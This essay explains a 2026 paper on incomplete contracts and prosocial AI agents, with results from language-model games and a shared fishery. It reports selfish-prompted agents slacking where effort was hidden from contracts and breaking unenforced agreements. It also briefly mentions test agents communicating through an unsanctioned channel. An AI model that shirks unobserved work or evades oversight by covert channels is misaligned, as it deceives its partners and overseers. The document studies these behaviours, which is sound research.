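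Ownership matters in this theory because the owner of an asset decides how to use it in situations the contract doesn't cover. Suppose the software runs on a platform that one of the firms owns. Each firm can spend 4 on adapting its work to the platform, which creates a value of 6, but they can't describe the adaptation in a contract. The owner keeps the full value of its own adaptation and gains 2. The other firm needs the owner's permission to use the platform, so it has to bargain after it has spent the money. If they split the 6 equally, it gets 3 after spending 4, so it doesn't adapt. If the platform were transferred to that firm, it would adapt, but the original owner wouldn't.

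Disposition can solve this problem even though ownership can't. If the firm without the platform adapts, it loses 1 and the owner gains 3, so it will adapt if it gives the owner's payoff a weight *w* above one third.

### The cooperation gap

In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to AI agents. They argue that when contracts can't distinguish everything that matters, no realistic mechanism achieves the highest welfare with self-interested agents, but prosocial agents can achieve it.

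Huang and colleagues' model starts with a list of states, or situations that might arise. The contract's language divides the states into groups called cells, and a rule can depend on the cell but not on the state within it. Suppose the finished software may have a security flaw, which the two firms can detect but can't prove to a court. If there is a flaw, delaying the release is best for the firms together; if there isn't, releasing at once is best. Both states fall in the same cell, so the contract has to treat them alike. Huang and colleagues call a cell incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in all of its states.

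An incontractible cell doesn't always reduce welfare, because the contract can leave the release date to the firms. They will choose well if a flawed release hurts whichever firm decides on it, but may choose badly if most of the harm falls on the partner. The theorem therefore needs a stronger assumption, strict incontractibility, which means that under every mechanism available to the designer, there is a positive chance of a state in which no best outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

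The cooperation gap of a mechanism is the average, over all states, of

(highest possible welfare) − (welfare in the best equilibrium under the mechanism)

According to the theorem, this gap is above zero for every available mechanism under strict incontractibility. The gap is at least the probability of the least likely state multiplied by the smallest welfare loss from missing a best outcome.

Prosocial agents add a weight on the group's welfare to their own payoff. Each agent maximises

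(own payoff) + λ × (sum of all agents' payoffs)

The sum includes the agent's own payoff, so with two agents a λ of 1 corresponds to a *w* of one half, and in general *w* = λ/(1 + λ). If λ is high enough, a best outcome becomes an equilibrium in every state, provided that any agent departing from it would lower the group's welfare. The agents must also know which state they are in, so a prosocial firm that can't detect the security flaw has no advantage over the contract.

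### How much does the theorem prove?

The proof takes only a few lines because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. If no best outcome is an equilibrium in some state, the best equilibrium in that state must be worse than the best outcome. The importance of the result therefore depends on how often the assumption holds.

Huang and colleagues give two conditions under which this assumption holds in a strict dilemma, where an agent always does better by defecting. Either an agent can defect without changing the evidence, so no fine or bonus can deter it, or the penalties are too small, as with the robot's owner who could pay at most 50. Both conditions are common. Huang and colleagues grant that the assumption fails if a contract can cover everything relevant, or if the designer can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome, but they regard fully complete contracts as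 unrealistic.

In 1999, the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a deeper objection to the theory of incomplete contracts. They argued that parties who can't describe future events can still agree on a procedure based on the payoffs those events would bring, provided they can forecast the payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. In the software example, the firms might use such a procedure to reveal whether there is a flaw, even though a court couldn't detect one. Critics replied that the parties often will renegotiate, and that people can't reason through such complex arrangements. The theorem doesn't settle this dispute, which is about how much a mechanism can get agents to reveal when they know more than the court.

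The theorem also shows only that the gap is above zero, not that it is large. Its size can be calculated for the game that Huang and colleagues used to test hidden effort. Each firm first chooses whether to contribute to the project or free ride on the other. It also chooses between high and low effort, but the contract can observe only the first choice. The numbers here are invented but follow the paper's formula.

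If both firms contribute with high effort, each gets 12. If one free rides on a high-effort partner, it gets 18 and the partner gets −6. If both free ride, each gets 0, and without a contract this is the only equilibrium. A contract can ban free riding, in which case the firms have the following choices.

| | Ben: high effort | Ben: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: high effort | 12, 12 | 9, 14 |
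| Ann: low effort | 14, 9 | 8, 8 |

This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Ann does better by slacking if Ben works hard, and by working hard if he slacks. In the best equilibria, one firm works hard and the other slacks, for a total of 23 out of a possible 24. Without a contract, the firms lose all 24, so the contract recovers 23 and prosociality is needed only for the last one. The proportions are the same in every prisoner's dilemma built with this formula.

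Gaining the last unit of the total requires a lot of prosociality. By slacking, Ann gains 2 and lowers the total by 1, so she works hard only if λ is above 2, which means *w* is above two thirds. The firms could also fail to reach one of the better equilibria. If neither knows which of them is supposed to slack, they may each work hard with probability one third, which is also an equilibrium but has an expected total of only 20.

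Repeated play can also recover the loss. If Ann works hard and gets 9 instead of 12, she knows Ben slacked, even though she can't prove it, and she can refuse to work with him again. Ben then gains 2 once but loses 12 on every later project, so slacking doesn't leave him better off if the chance of another project is at least one in seven. Economists call this kind of arrangement a relational contract. It works less well when bad luck can also lower Ann's payoff, because then she can't be sure Ben is to blame.

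### Language models with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In a stag hunt, cooperating is best if the other player does the same, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. Both games had a version with visible actions and one with hidden effort. Each was set in a story, such as two companies deciding how strictly to prevent criminals from misusing their AI models. Copies of the same model played each other once per game, for 27,000 games in all.

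Selfish agents were prompted to maximise their own payoff, prosocial agents were prompted to maximise the group's, and a third set received neither instruction. Some pairs had no contract. Others negotiated for up to five turns and were told that nobody would enforce the result. In the remaining pairs, a separate coding model turned the agreed text into a program that could fine players, transfer points or replace a visible action, but could not change anyone's effort.

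The table gives the results for the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, averaged over the five models. The paper defines efficiency as the percentage of games that ended in the single best outcome, with both players contributing at high effort. Any other outcome counts as zero, even one worth 23 out of 24.

| | Selfish | Uninstructed | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | 9 | 99.5 |
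| Unenforced contract | 10 | 89 | 100 |
| Enforced contract | 39 | 87 | 100 |

The effect of a contract depended on the type of agent that signed it. An enforced contract added 39 points for selfish agents and 78 for uninstructed ones, but almost nothing for prosocial agents, who were already close to 100%. An unenforced contract helped uninstructed agents nearly as much as an enforced one, but helped selfish agents very little. The selfish agents' 10% in the table comes entirely from GPT-5.4 mini, which reached the best outcome in 52% of its selfish games under an unenforced contract, while the other four models never reached it.

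Selfish agents contributed 82% of the time under enforced contracts, so they mostly complied with what the program could check and slacked where it couldn't. Still, 39% is better than theory predicts for self-interested players. If both firms in the example work hard with probability one third, they reach the best outcome in only one game in nine. The selfish agents earned 63% of what prosocial agents earned without a contract. Since the unavoidable loss in these games is small, much of the shortfall probably came from weak contracts and poor coordination. GPT-4o, which wrote less effective contracts than the other models, reached the best outcome in under 1% of its selfish games.

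In the version with visible actions, enforced contracts left a difference of 16 points between selfish and prosocial agents, which could be due to chance. With hidden effort, the difference was about 60 points. This supports the theory's main idea that disposition matters more where agents' actions are hidden from the contract. The stag hunt gave similar results. With hidden effort and an enforced contract, selfish agents reached the best outcome 32% of the time and prosocial agents 98%.

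The results for uninstructed agents are harder to reconcile with the paper's title. Huang and colleagues estimated each model's λ from its uninstructed play without a contract. The estimate was at or near zero for four of the five models, and they conclude that closing the gap requires an explicit prosocial intervention. Yet an unenforced agreement raised uninstructed agents from 9% to 89% without any instruction to care about the group. One of the published sample prompts tells the agents to honour their commitment, which may explain part of the increase. Agents without a stated goal may also have adopted the agreement as their goal. In either case, a λ estimated without a contract is a poor guide to how the same model behaves once it has agreed to something.

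GPT-4o was the exception, with an estimated λ of at least 4.1. Its choices were also the most random, and when choices are noisy, the method can't easily distinguish a strong concern for others from a weak response to any payoff. For GPT-5.4 mini, a negative λ fitted the data best, which would mean spite, but the method did not allow values below zero.

Beliefs about enforcement also changed behaviour. In a further test with Grok 4.1 Fast, the researchers varied only whether the prompt said that the contract would be enforced. In games with visible actions, the agents broke an enforced contract 4% of the time and an unenforced one 27% of the time. In a shared fishery, they exceeded a catch limit in 51% of their decisions when the contract was enforced and 85% when it was not. A rule also has to actually constrain the agents. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models,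 reported that supposedly isolated test agents had communicated through an unsanctioned channel.

### Badly written contracts in a fishery

For a longer test, Huang and colleagues added contracts to the GovSim fishery. Each month, the agents could propose rules, and a proposal needed three of the five votes to pass. In one version the fish doubled every month, as in the original game. In another, growth varied unpredictably, with factors of 1.5 and 2.5. The researchers also varied the number of prosocial agents from none to five. With steady growth, a group can sustainably catch at most 600 tons in 12 months.

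| Change | Effect on the group's catch |
|---|---|
| From no prosocial agents to five | +120 tons |
| Unenforced contract, steady growth | +32 tons |
| Unenforced contract, unpredictable growth | +30 tons |
| Enforced contract, steady growth | −28 tons |
| Enforced contract, unpredictable growth | −5 tons |

Groups of prosocial agents also survived about four months longer than groups of selfish ones. Enforced contracts did not raise the catch in either version, and with steady growth they lowered it. (The fall of 5 tons is small enough to be due to chance.)

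Incompleteness can't explain the poor result with steady growth, because the ideal rule, leaving 50 tons in the lake, is simple to write. But the models set limits far below what the lake could sustain. One group of GPT-4o agents, for example, allowed each fisher 1.5 tons a month until the stock recovered to 75 tons, and took away two months' catch from anyone who exceeded the limit. Selfish groups lasted an average of 6.2 months without a contract and 8.3 months with an enforced one, but enforced contracts cut the share of the sustainable catch that groups took from 84% to 65%.

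Groups also kept emergency rules for too long. With 70 tons in the lake, a group of Grok agents agreed that each would catch exactly 6 tons the next month and raise this to 10 once the lake was full. The coding model left out the increase and wrote a program that set every catch to 6 tons, which stayed in force until the group voted for a new rule. Under this program, the lake is full again after two months, and from then on the group catches 30 tons a month when it could catch 50. Groups renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which their enforced contract was provably inefficient. Economists had worried about the opposite problem, that people would renegotiate too readily for some contracts to work.

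A badly written contract does less damage when it isn't enforced, because agents can ignore it. That may explain why unenforced contracts raised the catch and enforced ones did not. Selfish agents tried to exceed the limit in 39% of rounds under unenforced contracts and 28% under enforced ones, where the program cut their catch back.

Prosocial agents also wrote poor contracts, as their goodwill did not make up for a lack of capability. In five runs with prosocial GPT-4o agents, enforced contracts and unpredictable growth, the lake survived every time, but in three of them each agent caught only about one ton a month.

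The version with unpredictable growth is also a weak test of the theorem. Prosocial agents have no information about how fast the fish will grow beyond what the contract already includes, so they can't fill that gap in the rules. They did better because they overfished less, and the benefit was about the same as when growth was steady.

### Prosociality as a design choice

In these experiments, prosociality was an instruction in the prompt. The fishery prompt even stated that if an agent caught 10 tons and the others caught 40, its reward would be 50. The agent did not have to sacrifice anything for the others, since the prompt defined its reward as the group's total. A result near 100% shows that the models can follow this instruction when they know what outcome is best. It is weak evidence about whether training could give them a lasting concern for others, or whether that concern would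 survive an owner's instruction to make more money. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the limits of using a prompt and suggest changing the model's weights instead.

The owner's choice of disposition is also a social dilemma in some cases. If both firms in the software example deploy prosocial agents, each firm gets 12. If Ann's firm switches to a selfish agent, it gets 14 and Ben's gets 9. The paper proves that in a strict dilemma everyone earns more when all cooperate than in any equilibrium among self-interested agents. But this compares a fully cooperative group with a fully selfish one, so it doesn't show that a firm gains by making its own agent prosocial, and here Ann's firm would lose 2 by doing so.

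One selfish agent can do much more harm in a larger group. Huang and colleagues concede that a single defector can cause a prosocial group in the fishery to collapse, and that it gains most when nobody else is exploiting the group. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code, or that someone could certify an agent's prosociality before a community admits it. Either arrangement would itself be an institution and would have to deal with defectors too, because disposition is harder to verify than conduct, and an agent could pass the inspection and slack afterwards.

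Prosociality can also harm people outside the group. If the two firms in the Cournot market gave full weight to each other's profits and none to buyers, they would divide the market, because that maximises their joint profit. A designer therefore has to decide whose welfare counts. Even within the group, maximising total welfare can be unfair to some members. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by using games in which the outcome with the highest total was also the fairest.

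### Institutional design and model-level alignment

Several of the same researchers, including Huang, Van Truong and Zhijing Jin, have also argued for better institutions. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues point out that groups of AI agents already share limited resources such as computing power, databases and open-source code. Their central claim is that agents can each be aligned and still produce a harmful result together, so researchers should evaluate models within the institutions they act under.

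The position paper concentrates on sanctions because they give rules their consequences. It argues that sanctions also depend on institutional functions that make them understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, and it doesn't call for more punishment. The fishery contract that took away two months' catch for one breach illustrates the concern about proportion. The paper proposes experiments that vary the models, the resource, the make-up of the group, the form of enforcement and how cooperation can recover after a breach.

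The two papers' main claims are compatible, although their titles seem to conflict. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* argues that good rules are not enough when agents are selfish, and the position paper argues that well-aligned individual models are not enough without good rules. Both can be true, partly because an aligned model need not be prosocial in Huang and colleagues' sense. For example, an agent that faithfully serves Ann's firm may slack at the expense of Ben's, and its owner would have no complaint.

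The two papers differ in emphasis. Huang and colleagues conclude that agents must be intrinsically prosocial to cooperate at scale, and in their one-shot games prosocial agents needed no contract. Doing without a contract depends on every agent being prosocial and knowing the best outcome. When owners can choose selfish agents, or a prosocial group sets its catch limit far too low, the group needs the monitoring and repair that the position paper proposes to study.

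Other researchers put more weight on institutions. In a governance proposal, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that training may have a limited effect on how models behave as agents in real settings, so alignment research should focus on the whole system of agents. They would shape behaviour through roles, incentives, observability and accountability. Huang and colleagues' results support this approach where a designer can observe the relevant conduct, but not where effort is hidden. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that collective alignment depends on both the models and the institutions, and calls for experiments that systematically compare institutional arrangements.
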